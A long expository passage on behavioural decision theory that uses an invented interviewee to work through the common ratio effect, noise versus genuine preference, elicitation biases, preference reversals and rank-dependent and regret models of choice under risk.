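For decades, researchers running common ratio experiments have usually asked each participant each question only once. In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2023) re-examined 143 such designs with 14,909 observations and found the usual pattern in 59.4%, no effect in 30.1% and the reverse in 10.5%. If errors behave as in the logit model, many of these results could come from people who maximize expected utility but sometimes make mistakes.

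McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) got around the problem in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* by asking people to name amounts of money. In one question, the person gives a certainty equivalent for, say, a 45% chance of $1,000. In the other, they name the amount that would make a 20% chance of winning it as good as a 9% chance of $1,000. Under expected utility, the two amounts are equal. The invented interviewee's function gives $348 for both.

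Someone with a real common ratio preference names a higher amount in the scaled-down question. If the interviewee named $350 and $430, for example, any prize between the two would produce the pattern. She would take a sure $400 because it is more than $350, but turn down a 20% chance of $400 because $400 is less than $430. Errors shift both amounts, but if they are as likely to raise the gap as to lower it, they won't produce a gap in a consistent direction.

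McGranaghan and colleagues put such questions to 900 people online and found no evidence of a systematic common ratio preference on average. They also had the same people make ordinary paired choices, and used these to show how noise can produce the pattern in people who lack the preference. But Echenique and Tserenjigmid report that individuals differed considerably, and that those whose amounts showed a common ratio preference were also more likely to show the pattern in their choices. An interviewer with a single client therefore can't infer from the average that the client's deviation is noise.

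Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that when errors affect utility, comparing average amounts is reliable only for people who are neutral to risk. Suppose the interviewee's judgment of the difference in expected utility is off by 0.05, equally often in either direction. In the certainty question, she names about $400 half the time and $298 the other half, for an average of $349. In the scaled-down question, the same error is five times as large relative to the chance of winning, so she names about $624 or $119. Those amounts average $371, which is $22 more than in the certainty question, entirely because of noise.

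That gap is in the direction of a common ratio preference. McGranaghan and colleagues (2022) had derived this bias in the online appendix to an earlier version of their paper, assuming concave utility and errors of equal size in both questions. Under those assumptions, the bias would have made them more likely to find a common ratio preference, so it can't explain why they didn't. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that, with other kinds of errors that still average zero, the average amounts can take almost any value.

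One can instead ignore the size of the gap and count how often each amount is higher. If noise is the only cause and the errors are symmetric, the two outcomes should be equally common. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues doubt that the errors are symmetric, partly because many earlier studies found discrepancies between people's choices and the values they state.

In a later experiment with 2,102 people, the original team varied the questions much more widely, using 20 combinations of winning chance and scaling factor (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026, *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*). They again relied mainly on the amounts people stated, but this time they found a common ratio preference on average. It grew stronger the more the chances were scaled down, and disappeared for the two mildest reductions. Because people had stated some amounts more than once, the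 team could also separate noise from differences in preferences, and they estimated that these differences accounted for about half of the variation in amounts.

The interviewer cuts the invented interviewee's chances to a fifth. A reduction this large is more likely to reveal a real preference, but it also leaves more room for logit noise to look like one, so choosing a different scaling factor can't settle whether a deviation is preference or noise.

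### Majorities and response times

Echenique and Tserenjigmid propose a stricter way to read paired choices. If errors are symmetric, a person picks the option they prefer at least half the time, however close the two are. An expected-utility maximizer who prefers the $400 might therefore choose the 20% chance of $400 only 55% or 51% of the time, but not 40%. Expected utility fails this test only when most choices favor the safer option in one question and the riskier option in the other.

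The majority test finds the common ratio pattern in 41% of the 143 earlier designs and the reverse in 7%. It finds each in 10% of the paired choices that McGranaghan and colleagues collected. Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute much of this difference to the choice of questions. Earlier experimenters mostly set the sure amount between 75% and 100% of the riskier gamble's average payoff, as the interviewer did here with $400 against an average of $450. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a chooser who misweighs probabilities and tried 3,645 combinations of prizes and chances. The pattern appeared in only 10.5% of them. In the rest, one option was too attractive for the scaling to reverse the choice.

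The majority choices in a group can still suggest a deviation from expected utility when there is none. McGranaghan and colleagues describe a population in which two thirds prefer the safer option in both questions and one third prefer the riskier option in both. The larger group always picks the safer option in the certainty question but chooses at random in the scaled-down one, while the smaller group makes no errors. Two thirds of the population therefore choose the safer option in the certainty question and one third choose it in the scaled-down one, although everyone maximizes expected utility. Echenique and Tserenjigmid answer that a test allowing for every such mixture would almost never detect a deviation. In 10,000 simulated experiments with a chooser who did misweigh probabilities, that test rejected expected utility 3 times, while the majority test rejected it 9,727 times.

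An interviewer can avoid the problem of mixed groups by repeating the questions to one person, but a bare majority of 11 answers isn't convincing. With σ = 0.05, the interviewee has a 95% chance of taking the $400 in most of her answers to the certainty question and a 37% chance of choosing the riskier option in most of her answers to the scaled-down question. Her majority answers would therefore fit the common ratio pattern in about 35% of such interviews and the reverse in only 3%, even though she has no such preference. Even after 100 repeats, her majority answer to the scaled-down question would be wrong about 14% of the time.

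Alós-Ferrer and colleagues get more information from each answer by timing it. People usually decide faster when they find one option much better, so the speed of an answer indicates how large the difference felt at that moment. For each pair of options x and y, the researcher counts how often the person has chosen x within one second, within two seconds and so on, and does the same for y. If x is ahead at some cut-offs and never behind, the person prefers x, because the felt differences favour x on average and errors that average zero can't cause that by themselves. This result doesn't depend on the shape of the utility function or of the error distribution. If x and y each lead at some cut-off, the researcher draws no conclusion.

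One of the Zurich students took the riskier option in 6 of 11 scaled-down questions and clearly preferred the sure amount in the certainty question. This student shows the common ratio pattern if a simple majority of choices counts as a preference. But the response times don't establish a preference in the scaled-down questions, so the pattern may be noise.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used three pairs of common ratio questions, and for each pair, response times established both preferences for 94 to 97 of the 115 students. Of these students, between 52% and 65% preferred the riskier option in the scaled-down question, but only 9% to 14% did in the certainty question. This is good evidence that the pattern is more than noise, though it depends on faster answers reflecting stronger preferences. Some answers to the certainty question could instead be quick because a sure amount is easier to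 understand than a gamble.

### Consistency without a formula

Economists who study purchases can check consistency without assuming a particular utility curve or error model. Suppose the interviewer gives the invented interviewee 100 tokens to spend on payments that depend on a coin toss. In one round, a dollar on heads costs 1 token and a dollar on tails costs 2. She buys $20 on heads and $40 on tails. In another round the prices are swapped, and she buys $35 on heads and $30 on tails.

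In the first round, she bought the $20 and $40 when the $35 and $30 she bought later would have cost only 95 tokens, leaving her some to spare. In the second round, she bought the $35 and $30 when the $20 and $40 would have cost 80 tokens. If she always wants more money, each purchase is evidence that she strictly prefers it to the other.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions in chains of purchases of any length. If a chain shows that bundle A is at least as good as bundle Z, the person must never buy Z when A would have cost less. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some increasing utility function explains all of them. His theorem also guarantees that if such a function exists, a concave one does too, so such purchases can never show that a person's utility function isn't concave.

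Real purchases often violate GARP, so researchers use an efficiency index to measure how badly. They shrink every budget by the same proportion when deciding which alternatives the person could have afforded. They then look for the smallest cut that removes all contradictions. In the example, any cut of more than 5% puts the $35 and $30 out of reach in the first round, so the index is 0.95. She behaves like someone who wastes at most 5% of her tokens. A score of 1 means her choices contain no contradictions.

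Most survey questions have no budgets to shrink, but the interviewer can count contradictions instead. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2020) study an experimenter who offers a person many pairs of options and looks for the preference that disagrees with the fewest choices. They assume that the person picks the option they prefer more than half the time, but the experimenter doesn't need to know the error rates. If the questions are drawn at random and cover the options well, the best-fitting preference approaches the person's true one as the number of answers grows.

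The experimenter must restrict which preferences are possible, because someone who was indifferent between everything could have given any set of answers. Chambers and colleagues mainly assume that whenever a person finds x at least as good as y, there are options close to x and y between which the person has a strict preference. Their guarantee applies to very large numbers of questions, so it is only limited reassurance for an interviewer with a few dozen answers.

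General consistency is also a weaker requirement than expected utility. The interviewee's answers to the certainty question and the scaled-down question don't contradict each other under GARP, because no option appears in both. Someone who gave the common ratio pattern every time could still have a perfect consistency score. When a person's answers are otherwise consistent, a recurring violation of independence is harder to blame on carelessness.

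*Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2024) measured both kinds of consistency in 308 people in Britain and Germany. Participants chose from the same 15 menus of two, three or four gambles in each of five rounds, without feedback, and could avoid a choice at a small expected cost. In the last round, a strict ranking of the gambles explained all the choices of 57.5% of participants, and expected utility explained all the choices of 40%, both nearly double the first-round figures. The difference, 17.5% of participants, had a consistent ranking that violated expected utility, and an interviewer would look for real deviations in this group.

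Fewer people violated independence as the rounds went on, although they received no new information. Some apparent deviations in a first interview may therefore disappear with practice. Memory alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, because people who repeated their earlier answers would have repeated their violations. The people who became consistent did better on tests of cognitive ability than those who didn't.

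A changed answer can also reflect indifference rather than error. About half of the people who were consistent throughout the experiment were indifferent between at least two gambles, so they could switch between them without contradicting themselves. Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak warned in 1959 that an analyst who explained every reversal as indifference would find it almost everywhere. Dohmen and Gerasimou avoid this by requiring the indifferences to fit into a single ranking of all the gambles.

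### When to call a deviation consistent

An interviewer can combine these methods by asking many similar pairs of questions, varying the amounts and chances enough that the person can't repeat a remembered answer. The interviewer should choose the pairs in advance, to avoid keeping only those that show the pattern, and should treat the first round as practice. The interviewer should also ask other questions between the two in each pair.

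The number of common ratio patterns then needs to exceed what noise could produce. If the person maximizes expected utility and picks the better option at least half the time, the expected share of pairs showing the pattern is at most half. This holds for every error model in the table above. With 20 pairs and errors that are independent across pairs, noise would produce 15 or more common ratio patterns at most about 2% of the time. The simulated interviewee would show the common ratio pattern ten times and the reverse pattern four times, which is not enough to rule out noise.

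This standard is hard to meet. Someone who has the common ratio preference but gives the opposite answer to a fifth of the questions would show the pattern in 64% of pairs, and would reach 15 out of 20 only about one time in five. An interviewer who finds the pattern in 12 or 13 pairs should therefore ask more questions rather than conclude that the deviation is noise. Repeating a few of the pairs exactly would help measure σ, and asking for amounts as well would show whether the deviation appears only when the person has to choose.

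## Deviations caused by how the question is asked

The invented interviewee said that a sure $400 was as good to her as a 50% chance of $1,000. The interviewer now holds the $400 fixed and asks what chance of $1,000 would match it. Her fitted function implies that she will say 50%, but she says 60%.

If she means both answers, a 50% chance of $1,000 is as good to her as $400, and $400 is as good as a 60% chance of $1,000. By transitivity, the two chances are equally good, but anyone who wants the money prefers the 60% chance. No utility curve fits both answers, because u(400) would have to be 0.50 and 0.60 at once. Assuming that she misjudges probabilities doesn't remove the contradiction either, as long as she still treats a higher chance as better.

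The gap can change an adviser's recommendation. Suppose the respondent has to choose between $400 and a 55% chance of $1,000. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.55. Her certainty equivalent implies a utility of 0.50 for the $400, so an adviser relying on it would recommend the gamble. Her probability equivalent implies 0.60, so an adviser relying on that would recommend the $400. The two questions involved the same money and the same kind of gamble and differed only in which number she had to supply, so unless the gap is response noise, it is a procedural effect.

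### Certainty equivalents against probability equivalents

Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, tested people with linked questions. Some people gave a certainty equivalent first and later a related probability equivalent, and others did the reverse. The four experiments covered both gains and losses, and all four revealed serious inconsistencies. Their size depended strongly on whether the question was about gains or losses, and on how willing the person had been to take risks in the first answer.

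Noise can cause some of this, because the second question is built on the first answer. If the interviewee carelessly says $450 instead of $400, her utility function implies that she will need a 55% chance to match it. If she says $350, she will need only 45%. Hershey and Schoemaker show that such errors can bias the results but would not produce the pattern they found.

The gap also appears between groups when each person answers only one type of question. In *An Endowment Effect for Risk*, Sprenger (2010) divided 136 students in San Diego into two groups. One group compared fixed gambles with changing sure amounts, and the other compared fixed sure amounts with gambles with changing probabilities. The first group was almost risk neutral. Students in the second group were three to four times as likely to be risk averse, even after Sprenger controlled for differences in numeracy, cognitive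 ability and self-reported attitudes to risk. He found the same gap within individuals in a second study of 76 students.

### The sure amount as a reference point

The leading explanation is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 to describe how people actually choose. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and a loss affects them more than a gain of the same size. This is called loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) estimated that the typical person weights losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains.

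When the interviewer holds the $400 fixed, the interviewee may start to think of it as hers. Winning $1,000 is then a gain of $600, and ending with nothing is a loss of $400, which counts as 2.25 × 400 = 900. If value is otherwise proportional to money, the gamble matches the $400 when

600p = 900(1 − p), so p = 900/1,500 = 0.6.

When the gamble is fixed and the sure amount varies, the respondent has no particular sum to lose. If she takes $0 as her reference point, every outcome is a gain or no change, so the extra weight she gives to losses does not affect her answer.

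The simple calculation matches her answer exactly because the example was invented to make it match. It doesn't explain her other answer, a certainty equivalent of $400. If value were proportional to money and she took probabilities at face value, her certainty equivalent would be $500. If u(400) is 0.50 instead, the gain and the loss are equal in utility, and a loss weight of 2.25 implies a probability equivalent of 69%. Her answer of 60% would imply a loss weight of 1.5.

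Sprenger prefers a version by the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, in which the reference point is whatever the person expects and can itself be a gamble. He suggests that people expect to get the fixed part of the question, which they see first. Someone who expects the gamble already expects its risk, so the model predicts that they will value the gamble at about its average payoff. In this version people also value the money itself, apart from any feeling of gain or loss, so a loss weight of 2.25 gives a probability equivalent of only 52% for the $400. Reaching 60% requires a weight of 3.5.

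Some evidence fits poorly with the idea that loss aversion also explains why people ask more to sell a lottery than they would pay to buy it. In a survey of 3,000 American adults with real payments, Chapman and colleagues found that the gap between a person's buying and selling prices was unrelated to separate measures of that person's loss aversion. *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* describes another experiment, in which most people subtracted the apparent losses from the money they had been given and judged the net result. However, that experiment tested losses from money people had been given, rather than from a sure amount stated in a question.

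People may also react differently to the same reference point. In *Reference Point Theory*, Mellers and Yin (2023) take the sure option as the reference point but estimate each person's sensitivity from how they say they feel about the outcomes. Some people respond more strongly to gains than to losses, which makes them more inclined to gamble. People who feel good about the sure option are often loss averse. So an interviewer can't assume a loss weight of 2.25 applies to a particular client.

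### Correcting the answers

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, proposed a method for cases where the interviewer cannot go back over the answers with the client. It uses prospect theory to infer the utilities behind the answers, then puts those utilities into ordinary expected-utility calculations to give advice.

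The correction allows for loss aversion and for probability weighting, which means treating a stated probability p as if it were a different number w(p). Suppose the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, and the person takes a sure outcome with utility u as the reference point. The gain from winning is then 1 − u and the loss from not winning is u. If λ is the weight on losses and the person's probability equivalent is p, the two sides balance when

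w⁺(p) × (1 − u) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × u,

where w⁺ is the weighting for gains and w⁻ the weighting for losses. Solving for u gives

u = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λw⁻(1 − p)).

For a certainty equivalent with the worst outcome as the reference point, the formula is u = w⁺(p). With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, the interviewee would treat a 50% chance of a gain as 42%, a 60% chance of a gain as 47% and a 40% chance of a loss as 39%. Her two answers then give these utilities for $400.

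| How the interviewer reads the answers | From her certainty equivalent | From her probability equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected utility | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Loss weight of 2.25, no probability weighting | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Loss weight of 2.25 and probability weighting | 0.42 | 0.35 |

For her, the full correction narrows the gap only from 0.10 to 0.07 and reverses its direction. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker report that the correction removed the discrepancy between the two methods in their own experiment, but it was less successful in later tests.

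Oliver (2003), in *The Internal Consistency of the Standard Gamble*, tested whether people's probability equivalents were consistent with one another. Suppose someone finds a middling lifespan as good as an 80% chance of the best outcome, and a shorter one as good as a 60% chance, with death as the alternative each time. If the shorter lifespan then replaces death as the bad outcome, a 50% chance of the best outcome should match the middling lifespan, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. In earlier health studies, people had often required a higher chance than their other answers implied. Oliver put such questions to 30 people and tried five corrections. Only the one with a loss weight and no probability weighting made the answers more consistent than plain expected utility did.

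In *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005) tested 65 economics students in Murcia in five sessions at least a week apart, using a different method in each. In the first session, students considered a gamble between full health and death and stated the chance of full health that would make it as good as a given period in poor health. When that period was 24 years in the milder of two poor health states, the median answer was 68%. In the second session, the researchers offered each student the gamble with the probability that student had stated, and asked how many years in the poor health state would be equally good. A consistent student would have answered 24 years, but the median answer was 27.

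With Tversky and Kahneman's values, the correction went too far, as it does for the interviewee, and certainty equivalents generally gave the higher utilities. The methods agreed much better when the researchers estimated the values from each student's own answers, though some differences remained. The better fit isn't surprising, because that version of prospect theory had four adjustable numbers to reconcile five utilities.

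The students also compared pairs of gambles in which the alternative outcome was death. They stated what chance of 24 years in full health would be as good as a 35% chance of 24 years in the milder state. The median answer was 17%, which under expected utility gives the milder state a utility of about 0.17/0.35 = 0.49, far below the 0.68 from the first session. McCord and de Neufville had recommended this kind of question in *Lottery Equivalents* (1986) because it avoids the special attraction of a certain outcome. In the published version of the Murcia study, Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2007) cite another experiment in which the utility of a single health state ranged from 0.48 to 0.80 depending on the procedure.

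The interviewee's answers follow the same order. Her probability equivalent puts u(400) at 0.60, her certainty equivalent puts it at 0.50, and her choice of a 9% chance of $1,000 over a 20% chance of $400 implies that it is below 0.45. The correction also changes which answer looks like the deviation. With u(400) at 0.50, her function fails to predict her answer to the scaled-down question, but with the corrected 0.42 it predicts the riskier option in both questions, so her choice of the sure $400 becomes the deviation.

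Even so, the interviewer shouldn't dismiss her common ratio pattern as another procedural effect. The certainty question and the scaled-down question offer her different options, and she may care about the difference, whereas the two equivalents are supposed to measure the same comparison.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

People can also contradict themselves when they choose between two bets and then put a price on each. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). They paired a bet with a high chance of a modest prize with one that had a lower chance of a larger prize. In their first experiment, 173 people chose between the bets in each pair and later stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of these people, 127 put a higher price on the other bet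 every time they had chosen the one more likely to win. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers betting their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding. They suspected that people hadn't had enough reason to think carefully, or had asked for high prices out of bargaining habit. In one of their pairs of bets, the first gave a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1, while the second gave an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $1.50. The average payoffs are almost equal, at $3.86 and $3.85.

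Participants who chose the bet more likely to win priced the other bet higher 56% of the time when they received a flat fee, and 70% of the time when their winnings depended on their answers. The opposite reversal, choosing the bet with the larger prize but pricing the likelier one higher, occurred in at most about one case in eight. Asking participants for an equivalent amount of money, without mentioning a sale, didn't remove the effect either.

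Suppose someone chooses the likelier bet but prices it at $3.50 and the other at $5. If the prices are true certainty equivalents, this person prefers the likelier bet to the other bet, finds the other bet as good as $5, prefers $5 to $3.50, and finds $3.50 as good as the likelier bet. One explanation is that the preferences really are cyclical, as they can be for people who anticipate regret. On this view, the reversal violates transitivity and isn't caused by how the question is asked.

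Another possible explanation is the method of payment. To encourage honest prices, experimenters often draw a random offer and buy the bet if the offer is at least as high as the stated price. A person who maximizes expected utility does best by stating their true price. In the 1980s, Charles Holt and, separately, Edi Karni and Zvi Safra showed that people who violate independence or the reduction of compound lotteries may do better by stating a different price. Their prices and choices can then conflict even if their preferences are transitive.

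Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated these explanations in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990). They added a sure amount between the two prices, such as $4 in the example. If the person takes the $4 over the bet they priced at $5, the price was too high. If they take that bet over the $4 and the $4 over the likelier bet, their choices run in a circle. Only about 10% of the reversals were circular. In about two thirds, the person had overpriced the bet with the larger prize. The researchers also paid people in a way that didn't depend on their exact prices, and the reversals continued.

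The researchers attribute the high prices to scale compatibility, which means that people give more weight to whatever is measured in the same units as their answer. Someone who has to name a price in dollars therefore gives more weight to the $16 prize. Noise may add to the effect, since a careless price can be too high by more for the $16 bet than for the $4 bet.

Scale compatibility could also account for part of the interviewee's gap. If naming an amount drew her attention to the $1,000 prize, her $400 answer was too high, and u(400) is above 0.50. Its effect on her probability equivalent is harder to predict. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues point out that people naming a probability may focus on either the chance of winning or the chance of losing. Hershey and Schoemaker simulated a similar effect, along with anchoring, strategic answers, regret and reluctance to give up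 what one has, and none of the five could explain their results alone.

### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

Anchoring is the tendency for answers to stay close to a number the person has just considered. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product, with a chance that they would have to buy at that price.

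In one experiment, students said whether they would buy each of several products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average for a keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet almost all the students valued the keyboard above a cheaper trackball, and the better of two wines above the other. The arbitrary number changed how much they would pay, but they still ranked similar products sensibly. Some psychologists conclude that people construct such valuations when asked for them.

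The effect may be weaker for gambles. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure and found very little anchoring with ordinary goods and none with simple lotteries.

The possibility still matters for the invented interviewee because her first three answers are so orderly. She named 40% of the prize in each of the first two halving questions. If the interviewer's opening offer influenced the $400, she may have kept to the same proportion in the next question. A power curve would fit just as closely if she had answered $500 and then $250, so the good fit is no evidence that her first answer was right. To check that answer, the interviewer can ask for the first certainty equivalent again on another day, once starting from a low offer and once from a high one.

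### Asking in two ways

Comparing rankings is easier than comparing numbers, because different methods should put outcomes in the same order even if they use different scales. Lenert, Morss and Goldstein (1997) built this comparison into a computerized interview about three side-effects of antipsychotic drugs. Forty-one healthy volunteers and 22 patients with schizophrenia rated the side-effects on a scale, compared them in pairs and gave probability equivalents.

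Ratings and paired comparisons ranked the side-effects consistently for 78% of the volunteers and 44% of the patients. For probability equivalents and paired comparisons, the figures were 80% and 61%. Nearly all the volunteers had said they understood the task. For two of the three side-effects, people with inconsistent rankings also gave higher utilities than people with consistent ones, for example 0.94 against 0.87 for tardive dyskinesia, a disorder of involuntary movements. Including their answers in an average may therefore make a side-effect look less serious than it is.

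People can rank options consistently and still give the wrong numbers. Students in a study by Ariely and his colleagues ranked similar products sensibly, though the prices they gave varied widely from one student to another. A little noise can also reverse two outcomes that a person finds almost equally bad, so an inconsistent ranking isn't always a sign of confusion. Methods may also agree about only part of the ranking. In *Preference Inconsistencies of a Rational Decision Maker*, Kassas, Palma and Zhang (2015) compared people's rankings with the order implied by their auction bids, and the two matched fairly well only for the favourite item.

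The interviewer should keep the preferences that both methods support and leave the rest open. Under expected utility, both of the interviewee's equivalents imply that she prefers $400 to any chance of $1,000 below 50%, and that she prefers any chance above 60% to the $400. Between 50% and 60%, the two methods imply opposite preferences, so the interviewer has no basis for attributing either one to her. Neither answer supports using the average of 55%.

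Two methods can agree and still be wrong if they share a bias. This matters for her common ratio pattern because she could be treating the sure $400 as a reference point in the certainty question, while the scaled-down question has no sure amount. Asking for probability equivalents wouldn't remove the problem, since her answer of 60% may already include extra probability to make up for the risk of losing the $400.

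The paired valuations that McGranaghan and colleagues used are a better second method, because the interviewer can keep a gamble fixed in both questions and ask only for amounts of money. The interviewer can then repeat the pair with different prizes and starting offers. If the person regularly names a higher amount in the scaled-down question, the pattern holds under both methods. If the two amounts are usually about equal, the interviewer can record that the person favours the sure option when choosing, but shouldn't include a general taste for certainty in her utility function.

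## Changing the function so that it fits the deviation

If the invented interviewee's common ratio pattern survives these checks, both in her choices and in the amounts she names, the interviewer may decide to treat it as something she wants. A review of the philosopher Lara Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* lists three responses to answers like these: reject expected utility, call the answers irrational, or redescribe the options so that the answers satisfy expected utility. An interviewer who wants to keep the answers must therefore change either the formula or the list of outcomes.

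### Allais's original problem

The problem that uses prizes of £2,400 and £2,500 is a variant of Allais's original. The original, which *The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2019) sets out in full, had prizes of 100 million and 500 million French francs. Later versions usually have prizes of $1 million and $5 million, with the same probabilities as the original.

| | Option A | Option B |
| --- | --- | --- |
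| First choice | $1 million for sure | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Many people choose A first and B second. If nothing has a utility of 0, these answers imply

u(1m) > 0.10u(5m) + 0.89u(1m), so 0.11u(1m) > 0.10u(5m),

0.10u(5m) > 0.11u(1m),

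and the two lines contradict each other.

Restating the choices with 100 numbered tickets shows how they bear on independence. On 89 of the tickets, A and B pay the same amount: $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. On the other 11, A pays $1 million and B gives a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. The two choices differ only in what the 89 tickets pay, and independence requires the person to ignore that difference. Mongin points out that this restatement depends on the reduction of compound lotteries. He adds that even splitting the sure million into an 11% part and an 89% part may not be neutral.

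Since about 1980, most economists have read the problem as evidence that expected utility wrongly predicts what people do. Mongin argues that Allais was writing about "the rational man" rather than "the real man". Allais thought that very prudent people would choose A and then B. On this reading, the pattern was a preference from the start, and the formula had to fit it.

### Weighting outcomes by rank

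The simplest change to the formula replaces each probability p with a weight w(p). This can greatly overvalue a gamble that has many outcomes. Suppose a person gives a 10% chance a weight of 0.19, and a gamble offers a 10% chance of each of ten prizes from $91 to $100. The weights add up to 1.9, so if the person values money in proportion to its amount, they would pay about $180 for a gamble that can't pay more than $100.

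Rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982, avoids this. Put the outcomes in order from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. The value of the gamble is

V = π₁u(x₁) + … + πₙu(xₙ), where πᵢ = w(pᵢ + … + pₙ) − w(pᵢ₊₁ + … + pₙ).

The weight on an outcome is the weighted chance of doing at least that well, minus the weighted chance of doing better. These weights always add up to 1. In a gamble with two outcomes, where the better one has probability p, the better one gets weight w(p) and the worse one gets 1 − w(p).

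Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, built this idea into their theory and proposed a formula for the weights:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

If γ is 1, then w(p) = p. If γ is somewhat lower, people overweight small chances and underweight moderate and large ones. Tversky and Kahneman argue that this happens because people notice changes in probability most near impossibility and certainty, so going from 90% to 100% matters more to them than going from 60% to 70%. They estimated the formula for 25 graduate students, who compared gambles with series of sure amounts in three sessions. The median γ for gains was 0.61, and the median exponent of the utility curve was 0.88.

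With γ = 0.61, w(0.5) is 0.42, so the invented interviewee's u(400) falls from 0.50 to 0.42, as it did when the interviewer corrected her certainty equivalent. The exponent of her power curve rises from 0.756 to about 0.95, so the curve is almost straight. The new function explains nearly all of her caution by the way she weighs chances, whereas expected utility explained it by the declining value of extra dollars. The new function also reproduces both of her common ratio choices.

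| Question | Value of the safer option | Value of the riskier option | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certainty question | u(400) = 0.42 | w(0.45) = 0.40 | Safer |
| Scaled-down question | w(0.20) × u(400) = 0.26 × 0.42 = 0.11 | w(0.09) = 0.18 | Riskier |

The switch occurs because cutting the chance of $400 from 100% to 20% reduces its weight by 74%, while cutting the chance of $1,000 from 45% to 9% reduces its weight by only 55%.

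Keeping the weights removes the deviation. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker's method instead corrects the utilities and then discards the weights, which makes her choice of the sure $400 the deviation. An adviser therefore has to know which reading to act on.

For Allais's original problem, rank-dependent utility allows A and then B only if

1 − w(0.99) > w(0.11) − w(0.10).

In words, the last percentage point before certainty must weigh more than the step from 10% to 11%. With γ = 0.61, the two weights are 0.088 and 0.009, so the condition holds easily. Even with these weights, the pattern still appears only if $5 million has between 1.05 and 1.47 times the utility of $1 million. Tversky and Kahneman's median exponent makes the ratio about 4.1, so a person with both median values would choose B twice. Tversky and Kahneman consider their formula a good approximation only for probabilities between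 0.05 and 0.95, so it is not very surprising that it fits poorly when there is a 99% chance of at least $1 million.

### Buchak's defence of the weights

A weight of 0.42 on a 50% chance looks like an error about the chance. If it is one, an adviser has little reason to respect it. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, defends a similar formula on which the person makes no such error. For a gamble with two outcomes, it is

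u(worse) + r(p) × (u(better) − u(worse)),

where r plays the part of w and p is the person's own estimate of the probability. Buchak's example is Rhoda, for whom r(p) = p². Rhoda knows that a fair coin lands heads half the time and would as soon bet on heads as on tails. But an even chance of an improvement adds only a quarter of that improvement to the value of the gamble, because she gives more weight to how things go if she loses.

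On Buchak's account, preferences combine three attitudes: how much the person values each outcome, how likely they think it is, and how much weight they give the worse possibilities relative to the better ones. Two people can agree on the first two and still differ on the third. One may want above all to secure a decent minimum, while the other will give up some of that minimum for a chance at something excellent. Expected utility theory allows only one way of weighing the worse possibilities against the better ones. Buchak sees no reason why a rational person must weigh them that way, since the choice is about which gamble best serves the person's aims as a whole.

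Rhoda gives Allais's pattern. If $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2, then in the first choice A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901. In the second, A is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and B is worth 2 × 0.10² = 0.02.

Rhoda doesn't show the invented interviewee's pattern, however. Dividing any chance by five divides its square by 25, so scaling down both options leaves her ranking unchanged. A milder function halfway between p and p² does produce the pattern. It makes u(400) equal to 0.375, which beats 0.326 in the certainty question, but in the scaled-down question the values are 0.045 and 0.049, so the ranking reverses. An interviewer who learns that a client gives extra weight to bad outcomes still has to find out the shape of r, and one kind of violation isn't enough to determine it.

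### Regret theory

Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published another alternative in 1982. Regret theory leaves the probabilities alone and assumes that people compare what they would get with what they would have got from the other option. List the ways the draws could turn out, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be what the two options pay in each case. The person prefers the first option if

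p₁Q(u(a₁) − u(b₁)) + … + pₙQ(u(aₙ) − u(bₙ)) > 0.

Q turns a difference in utility, d, into a felt difference that includes regret or relief. It treats differences in the two directions symmetrically, so Q(−d) = −Q(d). If Q(d) = d, the formula is expected utility. Regret changes choices when Q(d) grows faster than d, so that missing one large prize hurts more than missing two prizes half as large.

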